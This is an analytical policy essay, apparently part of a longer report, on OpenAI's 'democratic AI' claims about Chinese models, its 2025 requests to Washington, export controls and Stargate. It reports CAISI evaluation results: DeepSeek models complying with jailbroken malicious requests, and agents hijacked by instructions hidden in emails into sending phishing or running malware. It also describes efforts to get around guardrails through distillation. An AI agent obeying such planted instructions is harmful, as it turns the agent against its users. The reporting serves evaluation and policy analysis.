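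Users can modify R1 to remove its refusals, and several groups have released "uncensored" versions. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) found that the pro-government slant survived in such versions and appeared to be part of the training. Asked about natural disasters in China, for example, R1 treated government figures as infallible, presented the official response as effective and humane, and left out or played down dissenting voices. Readers who don't know the subject may not notice this slant as easily as they would a refusal.

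OpenAI's second principle calls for users to direct AI tools as they see fit. A downloadable model that users can modify gives them more of that freedom than ChatGPT does. By that principle, R1 is the more democratic product, regardless of how it answers questions about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI released its own open-weight models in August 2025, and the accompanying *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented them as part of the company's effort to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few".

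### What government testers found

OpenAI made its claims before the US government had published any test of DeepSeek. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security (2026) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated.

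The first published evaluation came on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some private so that developers could not train on the questions.

Three of the results bear on OpenAI's claims. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. An attacker can also hijack an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. In simulations, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey such instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek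 models on both measures. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American ones.

The evaluation's gap between 94 and 8 percent supports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek's models were more likely to help with illicit acts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation by saying "American AI dominates", so his department clearly had a message to promote, but the gap is too large to be explained by spin.

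The evidence doesn't support OpenAI's explanation for DeepSeek's results. OpenAI attributed the difference to the CCP, which in its view treats violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw". If that were the cause, other Chinese models should comply with malicious requests about as often. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company under the same government. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it worked either. The likelier explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into safeguards.

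GLM-5.2 still had serious weaknesses. It refused none of ten tasks that required building working exploits, which suggests that its safeguards respond more to openly malicious wording than to dangerous work. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their extra filters switched on. Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a self-hosted Chinese model and an American service, but it cannot separate the effect of a model's country of origin from that of open weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, can also train away its refusals.

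#### Censorship

CAISI's clearest figures on censorship come from its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI asked the model questions and measured the share of CCP talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had also called R1-0528 the most strictly controlled version of DeepSeek to date.

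However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on around 30 topics and found that their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The two results may differ because a company can add filters to a chatbot that are not in the underlying model, or because the models and questions were different.

Slanted answers also turn up on subjects that have little to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a study by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), found CCP messaging in about a third of Kimi's answers to politically sensitive questions about other countries, and in about a quarter of DeepSeek's. Some answers ignored the country in question and recited Chinese policy instead. For a Slovak or Kenyan user, these answers support OpenAI's concern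 more strongly than a refusal to discuss Taiwan would.

A model can be slanted without anyone ordering its developer to make it so. Language models in general have Chinese state media in their training data, so American models pick up some of the same material, especially in Chinese. CAISI's comparison shows how much more slanted Chinese models are than American ones.

#### The newest results

CAISI's 2026 evaluations mostly concern capability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and trailed the American frontier by about eight months as of April 2026. The model was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The cost advantage had moved toward DeepSeek since September 2025, when CAISI found an American model to be 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance.

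In the latest test, from July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the capability comparison, so the comparison does not show how often those models would have refused the same work.

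None of these three 2026 evaluations includes a censorship score, so the US government's latest published evidence on Chinese models' political behavior, which OpenAI emphasizes in its contrast, is from December 2025.

### Surveillance with American models

OpenAI's most direct evidence that government agencies use AI to control people comes from its threat reports, which describe accounts it has banned for misuse. In February 2025 OpenAI reported on a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI described banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help write proposals for large-scale social media monitoring. One user wanted help with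 a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

Only OpenAI has the conversation logs, so outsiders can't check these accounts, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. But the accounts are specific enough to take seriously, and they fit what researchers have documented about Chinese surveillance for years.

They also complicate the idea that democratic AI is AI from a democratic country, because these people were using an American model. The tool in the February case appeared to run on another American model, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. OpenAI stopped the ChatGPT users because it could see what they were doing and close their accounts, which Meta could not do to someone running a downloaded copy of Llama. Here OpenAI's third principle depended on a company monitoring its own customers, which only works for models the company hosts.

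### The distillation complaint

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a memo complaining about DeepSeek. The memo's subject was "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Mahmood (2026), who testified to the committee for the America First Policy Institute. The memo mainly accused DeepSeek of distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

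OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out, according to Bloomberg in the Taipei Times (2026). CyberScoop reported that the House committee's 2025 report had already quoted an unnamed OpenAI executive, who said that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's guardrails to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI gave more detail in the 2026 memo. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026), who saw it for Reuters, reported OpenAI's claims that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

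Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek. Mahmood noted that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies. They are competitors too, but the general accusation is credible because all four companies reported the same kind of activity on their own systems. It is much less clear how much DeepSeek's models benefited from this activity.

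Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copied model can acquire the abilities of the original without its safeguards. OpenAI told the committee that Chinese developers were "actively cutting corners when it comes to safely training and deploying new models". FDD reported that the memo also described possible efforts to get past ChatGPT's protections on chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in another memo that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, ASIS International reported.

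None of this depends on China being authoritarian. A startup in California could also distill ChatGPT, and it would break OpenAI's terms of service just as DeepSeek is accused of doing. Fair competition is the most relevant of the three principles, but CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI itself faces lawsuits from people who say it took their work to train its models. China's involvement does change the remedy, because American courts have much more power over a company in California than one in Hangzhou.

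*The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay critical of Washington's response to distillation, warned that a bill in Congress, an executive order and investigations of American companies that build on Chinese models could add up to an effective ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States. By July 2026 Trump officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. But according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), Greg Brockman told reporters that month that solving the problem was "ultimately" a technical question and that OpenAI already had systems in place to prevent distillation.

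## What did OpenAI ask of Washington in 2025?

A week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025). In the foreword, Chris Lehane wrote that Britain had some of the earliest cars but stunted its industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited vehicles to four miles an hour and required a person with a flag to walk ahead of each one. American officials instead built roads and a national highway system, and the United States came to dominate the industry. Lehane wanted the federal government to clear the way for AI in the same spirit. His account leaves out the safety standards for new cars that Congress ordered in 1966 after decades of road deaths.

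In March, OpenAI turned the Blueprint into a list of requests in response to the administration's call for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It described four advantages it thought China had: the Chinese government could quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money; it could press countries that needed infrastructure funding to adopt its AI; Chinese developers could escape the laws that American states were passing; and they could ignore copyright. To offset each in turn, OpenAI asked for public support for data centers and power, an export policy that promotes American AI, relief from state laws, and protection for training on copyrighted work. It also asked for faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, drawing a comparison with Chinese targets for AI in public administration, security and the military.

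### Relief from state laws

OpenAI cited a count of 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced by early March 2025. It argued that such laws would burden only the American side of the AI race, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

OpenAI proposed giving "liability protections", including an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, to companies that volunteered to work with a single office in the Commerce Department. The office could be a remade version of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test frontier models. It would test models at secure federal sites, share classified intelligence about threats, coordinate technical standards and help companies win government contracts.

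The complaint about enforcement is fair, because California can fine a company in San Francisco but can do little about a developer in Hangzhou whose model Californians download. The 781 figure is less helpful, because it covers any bill that touches AI, and OpenAI wanted an exemption only from rules about frontier model security. The one such rule it named was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024. Sherwood News covered the submission under the headline "OpenAI: America needs to be more like China to beat China at AI". It pointed out that the United States had barely restricted AI development, and that Americans had built most of the technology behind the boom without China's supposed advantages.

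The government would have gained little from the trade. Suppose a company volunteered a new model and federal testers found that it gave real help with building a biological weapon. Under the licensing system Altman proposed in 2023, an agency could have refused the license. Under the March proposal, the testers would report their findings to the company, which would decide what to do. Even if a state had a law requiring developers to hold back such models, it could not enforce that law against the company. If the company were OpenAI, it might well hold the model back under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, but nobody could require it to.

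Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about the January version, in which OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for preemption (federal law overriding state law). The group thought OpenAI had conceded very little in exchange for total relief from state safety rules. However, OpenAI limited preemption in the Blueprint to the kinds of risk that national security agencies would handle, and it wanted states to keep experimenting with AI in areas such as education and healthcare.

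The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the harshest reading in *OpenAI #11*, accusing OpenAI of seeking exemption from all liability and calling the proposal legally incoherent. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, and the exemption it described was narrower than he claimed. But the phrase "liability protections including preemption" leaves the other protections undefined, so his suspicion had some basis.

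The best argument for OpenAI's position is that state regulators lack the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon, and that one competent federal test is better than fifty improvised ones. This argument supports federal testing, but it doesn't justify making the testing voluntary. Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, also asked for preemption, according to a comparison of the submissions in Just Security.

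### Who may buy American chips

Second, OpenAI asked for a revision of the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if the models were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

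Access to chips depended on the buyer's country. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt from the limits and about 120 countries faced a cap. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips at all.

BIS measured the cap in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) put each country's allowance for 2025 to 2027 at 790 million of these units, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running together at a third of their top speed, those chips would take about ten weeks to perform 10^26 operations. A capped country could therefore have trained one model as large as those whose weights the rule controlled, but this would have left its chips little capacity for other work during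 those weeks.

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers and change who belonged in them.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 allies, exempt from the caps | Allies and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of passing chips on; no caps |
| Tier 2 | About 120 countries, each with a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027 | Only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or technology reach Tier 3; stricter security and a path to Tier 1 |
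| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries; no access | China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo; no access |

BIS put Switzerland, for example, in the second tier, which capped its chip imports. If Swiss companies wanted 120,000 H100s by the end of 2027, the basic allowance would cover 50,000. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a country could double its allowance through an agreement with the United States, but that would still leave the Swiss 20,000 short. They could fill the gap through a company that had obtained "validated end user" status by making verifiable security and human rights commitments, because its purchases would not count against the cap.

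Under OpenAI's version, American officials would consider whether Switzerland had committed to democratic AI principles and whether chips were likely to leak from it. If satisfied, they would let Swiss companies buy all 120,000 chips. For security, OpenAI suggested that the data centers might have to exclude Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips, stay under the control of companies based in Tier 1 countries, and have no ties to the Chinese military or intelligence services.

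Saudi Arabia, which was also in the second tier of the Biden rule, is harder to place. It is an absolute monarchy, and OpenAI described Tier 1 countries as ones that deploy AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", which is difficult to say of the Saudi government. But OpenAI reserved Tier 2 for countries with a record of letting chips leak, and Tier 3 for China and countries under an arms embargo. A monarchy with a clean record on chips fits none of these descriptions. Officials would have had to decide such cases while American companies were eager to make the sale.

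OpenAI described the policy in sales terms. It defined the total addressable market, which in business planning means everyone who could conceivably buy a product, as the whole world except China and its few allies. It defined the serviceable addressable market, the part a company can actually reach, as the countries that "prefer to build AI on democratic rails", and it asked the government to help as many of them as possible commit. A company normally defines its serviceable market by its own limits, such as where it has a license to operate. OpenAI defined it by the buyer's political preference, which makes buying American technology nearly the same as joining the democratic side.

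The Internet Governance Project concluded that OpenAI simply meant "using our product" by alignment with democratic values. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI also wanted buyers to make commitments about how they would use AI. But OpenAI described only how a country could move up a tier, not how it could move down if its government later used AI against its own citizens.

OpenAI also proposed coordinated global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure. The Internet Governance Project called the strategy "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it uses trade to build state power, and thought OpenAI wanted to become a national champion under government protection. It predicted that treating software as a matter of geopolitics would bring more restrictions on everyone, including American companies. Something similar happened in June 2026, when Sherwood News reported that the Trump administration, citing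 national security, had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone. The case shows how readily officials will now restrict an American model on security grounds, though it doesn't show that rivalry with China causes such orders, since the government's stated evidence was a possible way around one model's safeguards.

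Just Security reported that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead wanted the United States to release versions of open Chinese models with the hidden censorship removed. This would leave users with more choices than a ban would, but "uncensored" versions of R1 have kept a pro-government slant, which suggests that removing the censorship is harder than it sounds.

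#### Anthropic's opposite conclusion

Anthropic also cited competition with China but wanted the opposite. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department in April, the company called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and asked the administration to preserve and strengthen it.

The two companies disagreed about the effects of restricting American chip sales to countries in the middle tier. If a sale goes through, someone may smuggle the chips to China or rent them to a Chinese developer. If the United States blocks the sale, the buyer may turn to Huawei and build on Chinese technology for years. Which policy better protects the American lead depends on which of these happens more often, and OpenAI offered no estimate of either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, emphasized the second risk that May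 when he told senators that the race would depend on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

OpenAI also suggested tightening the controls on China by extending them to the chips needed to run models at large scale and to components for making advanced chips. It named no products, but Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that fell below the controls' threshold, is an obvious candidate for the first group.

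### Copyright and the end of the race

OpenAI's most dramatic claim was about copyright. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", especially when the result is something new that doesn't replace the original. OpenAI argued that training a model qualifies because the model learns patterns from works and does not reproduce them. It also argued that Chinese developers would certainly have "unfettered access" to copyrighted data, and that if American companies were left without fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

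The claim about Chinese developers is plausible, though OpenAI supported it by saying "there's little doubt". The rest of the argument is weaker, because developers who lost fair use could still pay for the data. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organizations, proposed licensing agreements in its own submission. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's legal position was defensible but preferred mandatory licensing like that for radio, where stations can play any song for a set fee.

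Some rights holders might refuse, though, leaving American companies with less data. Earlier in the same submission, OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If that is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. Losing half the resources would then lower intelligence by log10(2), or about 0.3, of that amount, and losing a fifth would lower it by about 0.1. A company could recover either loss by spending more on compute.

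The formula is about resources in general. Books and journalism are probably better training material than the average web page, so the true effect of losing them could be larger, but it would have to be far larger to end the race. Mowshowitz found the claim absurd and thought OpenAI knew that better than anyone.

OpenAI's stronger point was that stopping American companies from training on the work of writers and artists gives them little protection if Chinese companies train on it regardless. But it would still let them be paid by the companies they can sue. Mowshowitz quoted Alexander Doria, who argued that the case for fair use was weakening because OpenAI's newest models compete directly with writers, journalists and Wikipedia editors. Doria's examples contradict OpenAI's claim that training does not erode the commercial value of existing works.

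OpenAI's actual requests were mild by comparison. It asked the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, assess how much data those companies could get, open up more government data, and weigh in on court cases where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk.

### Public money, power lines and federal customers

In the Blueprint, OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that any of it the United States didn't attract would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. By March, OpenAI was putting the figure at "hundreds of billions". It gave no evidence that these investors could choose only between the United States and China. A fund put off by slow American permits could build in Japan or France, or invest in something other than data centers.

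Some proposals would cost the government little. OpenAI wanted faster approvals for transmission lines, which can take ten years or more, and "AI Economic Zones" with quicker permits for power plants. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the submission's rhetoric, supported both as long as they only cleared away permits and regulations. Other proposals would use public money or authority. OpenAI endorsed tax credits, loans, guarantees and government "offtake", a promise to buy a project's output in advance. It also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give certain orders priority, to get gas turbines and transformers to data centers sooner, though other buyers of transformers, including ordinary utilities, would then wait longer.

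Guarantees and offtake agreements move risk from investors to taxpayers, who would pay if demand for AI fell short. In the Blueprint, OpenAI justified this by saying that private markets alone might not be enough. Mowshowitz called the incentives an unnecessary handout, arguing that industry would gladly invest if the government removed obstacles. OpenAI's plans lend him some support, though they may not all be carried out. By October, it was describing over $400 billion of planned investment in its data centers over three years.

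OpenAI was far from alone in wanting more electricity. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027.

Finally, OpenAI asked the government to become a better customer. It complained that security approval for cloud software under the FedRAMP program took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world. It proposed a faster route for vendors that met criteria such as being incorporated in the US and having their own model in the top 20 of a recognized evaluation. Most start-ups would not meet these criteria, though OpenAI easily would. It also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

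OpenAI justified the request by arguing that Washington should set an example of a government that uses AI to keep people "safe, prosperous, and free". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked in its submission for independent oversight of AI in national security and warned against wasting money on "snake oil". Sherwood News noted that, a week before OpenAI's submission, Axios had reported on a State Department plan to use AI to find foreign nationals whose visas it could revoke because of what they had said or done. Such a plan is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's third principle, which opposes government use of AI to control people, but OpenAI attached no conditions to its request that would have ruled the plan out.

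### The risks OpenAI named

In its March submission, OpenAI said that frontier models could worsen cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also said that China could steal secrets, model weights or chip designs, and that foreign models might contain back doors. All of these dangers involve people or governments doing something with AI or to an AI company.

OpenAI did not mention loss of control in the submission, though it wrote that the American AI sector was approaching AGI and that models were catching up with human intelligence at an increasing rate. Those two developments make loss of control a serious possibility. The federal office OpenAI proposed could have tested for the problem, but OpenAI did not ask it to. The risks in the Blueprint were similar: misuse by criminals, terrorists and states, and industrial espionage.

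John Pressman offered a reasonable defense of OpenAI's submission, the best Mowshowitz had seen. He argued that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay ahead, and OpenAI answered that question. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had also pushed existential risk to the margins of its submission, though he found its proposals more careful. He also credited OpenAI with good work on alignment elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers were evidently still thinking about loss of control in March 2025, but its lobbyists were not raising it with the White House.

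Altman came closer two months later, in his written statement for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) included a short paragraph saying that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe" and that its capabilities would create "new risk areas", which he did not specify. He was also confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, and he wanted an American-led version of AI to prevail over an authoritarian one. Goldman (2025), who covered the hearing for Fortune, noted a "notable absence" of AI safety in his testimony, which is nearly right.

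In answer to the senators' questions, Altman said that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he also said that proposals to make developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help develop standards. The other three said yes, but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). His answer was less supportive than OpenAI's March submission, which had asked the government to coordinate the development of technical standards for frontier models.

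### The "electron gap"

Over the rest of 2025, OpenAI's argument shifted toward electricity. In June, its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* noted that China had approved ten nuclear reactors in 2024. OpenAI proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve", in which the government would sign long-term contracts for compute, much as it stockpiles oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The contracts would give investors confidence to build power plants and make the government a large, dependable customer for companies that sell compute. To share the gains, OpenAI suggested trusts that would pay communities near its data centers, modeled on the fund that distributes Alaska's oil revenue.

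By September, OpenAI (2025) was describing an "Electron Gap" with China, which had 33 reactors under construction while the United States had none. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, Lehane (2025) asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

The gap is real but matters less to the AI race than Lehane implied. Much of what China adds is solar and wind power, which produces well below its rated capacity most of the time, and most of the new supply goes to factories, homes and vehicles. Chinese AI developers are also short of advanced chips because of the export controls that OpenAI wanted to keep, and this holds them back even when they have plenty of power. Electricity is a tighter limit for American companies, which can buy the chips, so there is a good case for building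 power plants in the United States whatever China does.

In the same letter, Lehane asked for tax credits for data centers and grid equipment, a strategic reserve of copper and other materials, and a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. He repeated the request for preemption, this time as a reward for companies that partner with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. He also asked the government to give CAISI the staff and technical means it needed.

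Lehane also made what may be the most useful safety request in any of OpenAI's 2025 papers, a general authorization for vetted personnel to test whether models give dangerous chemical or biological advice. Export law can treat sharing sensitive technical information with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States, so a company may need a license before some of its own staff can do this testing. The authorization would remove an obstacle to finding dangerous capabilities, and the argument for it doesn't depend on any claim about China.

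### What became policy

The diffusion rule was the first of these questions to be settled. Exporters had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it (BIS, 2025), but on 13 May the bureau began to rescind it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS promised a replacement without giving its date or content. The rescission removed the country caps, as OpenAI had asked, but also the three-tier framework it had wanted to keep, along with any chance to tie access to democratic commitments.

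OpenAI was one of many to give their views on the chip export rule. The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributed the decision to rescind it to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Cantwell and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the rule.

The idea of using export policy to promote American AI did better. In July 2025 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which aimed to get American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide. The Commerce Department launched a program to carry it out that October. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* described the program's goals as advancing American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence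 on the AI of foreign adversaries. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reported plans for a "menu" of export packages that the government would promote to allies and partners. The Department of Commerce (2026) accepted proposals from April to June 2026. The program resembles OpenAI's "commercial growth lens", but its stated goals concern whose technology a country buys, and OpenAI had also wanted to know how the country would use it.

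OpenAI got part of what it wanted on state laws. CyberScoop reported that Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that curbs states' ability to regulate AI. But OpenAI had said in March that overriding state laws takes an act of Congress. The company later changed its position, calling for mandatory national rules in September 2026.

The testing office now exists as CAISI, which the Commerce Department formed from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISI has since evaluated Chinese models, as OpenAI had requested. Lehane reported progress on other requests by October 2025, though he was writing to the administration and had good reason to flatter it. He credited it with a faster FedRAMP process, an extension of the tax credit for chip factories, and a first step toward common rules for connecting large users, such as data centers, to the grid. He was still asking for most of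 the rest, including the transmission lines and the broader tax credits.

Copyright is the area where it is hardest to judge whether OpenAI got what it asked for, because it had mostly asked the government to monitor, assess and weigh in, and the courts will decide whether training counts as fair use.

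## What are Stargate and OpenAI for Countries, and who are the partners?

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), this new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The two companies wrote that it would "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect the national security of America and its allies. In May, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, offering to help build similar data centers abroad.

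### Stargate in the United States

Stargate's first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, the American software company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. The chip designers Arm and Nvidia joined as technology partners, along with Microsoft. Through MGX, a Gulf monarchy's fund was helping to pay for American leadership in AI from the start, four months before the UAE got its own Stargate project.

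The partners intended to invest $500 billion in Stargate and said they would start by deploying $100 billion "immediately". S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) treated only the smaller sum as a commitment. By October 2025, OpenAI was describing over $400 billion of planned investment and nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, against targets of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Planned investment is what the partners expect to spend once they have secured land, power, chips and loans. Projects at that stage can still shrink or move, and the total is a poor guide to how much the partners had already spent.

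Construction was furthest along in Abilene, in west Texas. At the White House launch, Oracle's Larry Ellison said that ten data centers of 500,000 square feet each were under construction there and that the site would expand to 20, according to Maginative's *SoftBank, OpenAI, and Oracle Launch $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Initiative*. The work must have begun before Trump took office, because ten buildings of that size could not have been started in a day. Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided to do this unless you won," which may still be true of the wider plan.

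### The offer to other governments

Stargate was a company in January, but by late May OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described it as "OpenAI's AI infrastructure platform". The name now covered projects that foreign companies would build in their own countries.

OpenAI for Countries, launched on 7 May, set the terms for these projects. OpenAI and the partner governments would share the cost, in proportions that would vary by country. OpenAI wrote that many governments had asked for help to build their own Stargates, and it aimed for ten projects in a first phase. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* reported that Lehane told Axios the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that OpenAI had a "window" to get much of the world building on the democratic kind.

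The first term was help with building data centers inside the partner country, which OpenAI said would support "the sovereignty of a country's data". A health ministry could, for example, use ChatGPT on patient records without sending them to Texas. But the country still depends on OpenAI for the model and on the American government for access to chips. In August 2025 OpenAI added its new open-weight models to the program. These are less capable than its proprietary models, but they give a government more sovereignty because it can keep running them even if OpenAI or Washington withdraws support.

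Next, OpenAI would provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, to improve healthcare, education and public services. The partner government gets a service it could not build and some influence over how the service behaves. OpenAI gets a national user base with the government's endorsement.

In the third term, on security and safety, OpenAI promised to keep investing in controls on its models, including the physical security of the data centers. It also wrote that respect for democratic processes and human rights was critical to AI safety. This is the offer's only mention of human rights, and OpenAI did not ask partners to agree to anything on the subject.

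OpenAI and its partners would also raise a national start-up fund and both put money into it. Local founders would get capital, and many would presumably build on OpenAI's models and become its customers.

The partner country would then invest in expanding the global Stargate project. Unusually for a customer, a country that wants a data center at home would also help finance OpenAI's infrastructure elsewhere. OpenAI said the money would support "continued US-led AI leadership" and a growing "network effect for democratic AI". A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it. Here, each new country would bring revenue and developers that help improve the models, and better models would attract more countries.

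OpenAI would coordinate all of this with the US government. It told partners that it was working with the officials who oversee export controls. Those controls give Washington a veto, because a large AI data center is of little use without American chips.

These terms closely fit the idea of a US-led advantage in AI. Foreign investment adds to the compute available to an American developer, and foreign users add to the adoption of American AI. The partner country gets better technology sooner than it otherwise would, and the United States gets investment and a government that has sided with it.

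OpenAI set no test of whether a partner was democratic. A government could qualify by wanting American AI and satisfying American officials.

### The rules OpenAI wrote for itself

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published its approach to security. Besides building a coalition for U.S.-built AI, the company aimed to "extend and maintain our technology leadership" and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so partners could expect good data centers but not the most advanced ones.

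OpenAI promised to protect its models with strong encryption, security features built into the hardware, and a "zero-trust" design, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. It also promised to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and to let no person or organization have access without its direct approval. These measures guard against the partner as well as outside thieves, since the staff of a local data center are well placed to copy a model's weights.

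OpenAI's most important safety promise was a review before each deployment. It acknowledged that some advanced models might carry risks under its Preparedness Framework that were "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It could therefore run a model in Texas and refuse to run it in Abu Dhabi. It did not say which environments would fail the review, or whether it would disclose a failure.

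All of these controls restrict who can access a model, but they don't prevent a government with OpenAI's permission from misusing it.

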